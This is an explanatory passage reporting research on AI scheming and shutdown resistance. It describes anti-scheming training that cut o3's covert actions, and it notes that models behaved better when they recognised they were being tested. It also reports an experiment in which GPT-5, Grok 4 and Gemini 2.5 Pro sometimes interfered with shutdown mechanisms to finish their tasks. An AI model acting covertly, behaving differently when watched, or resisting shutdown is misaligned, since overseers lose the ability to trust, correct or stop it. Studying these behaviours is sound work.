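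A similar method reduced deception in a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against acting covertly. Across a wide range of tests, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made them behave better. The improvement may therefore be smaller in ordinary use.

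Written instructions can also fail when they conflict with a task. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through a series of tasks were warned that starting the next one would lead to a shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority over a user's requests. Nobody had written a utility function for these models, so a system can pursue a task too rigidly without being given one.
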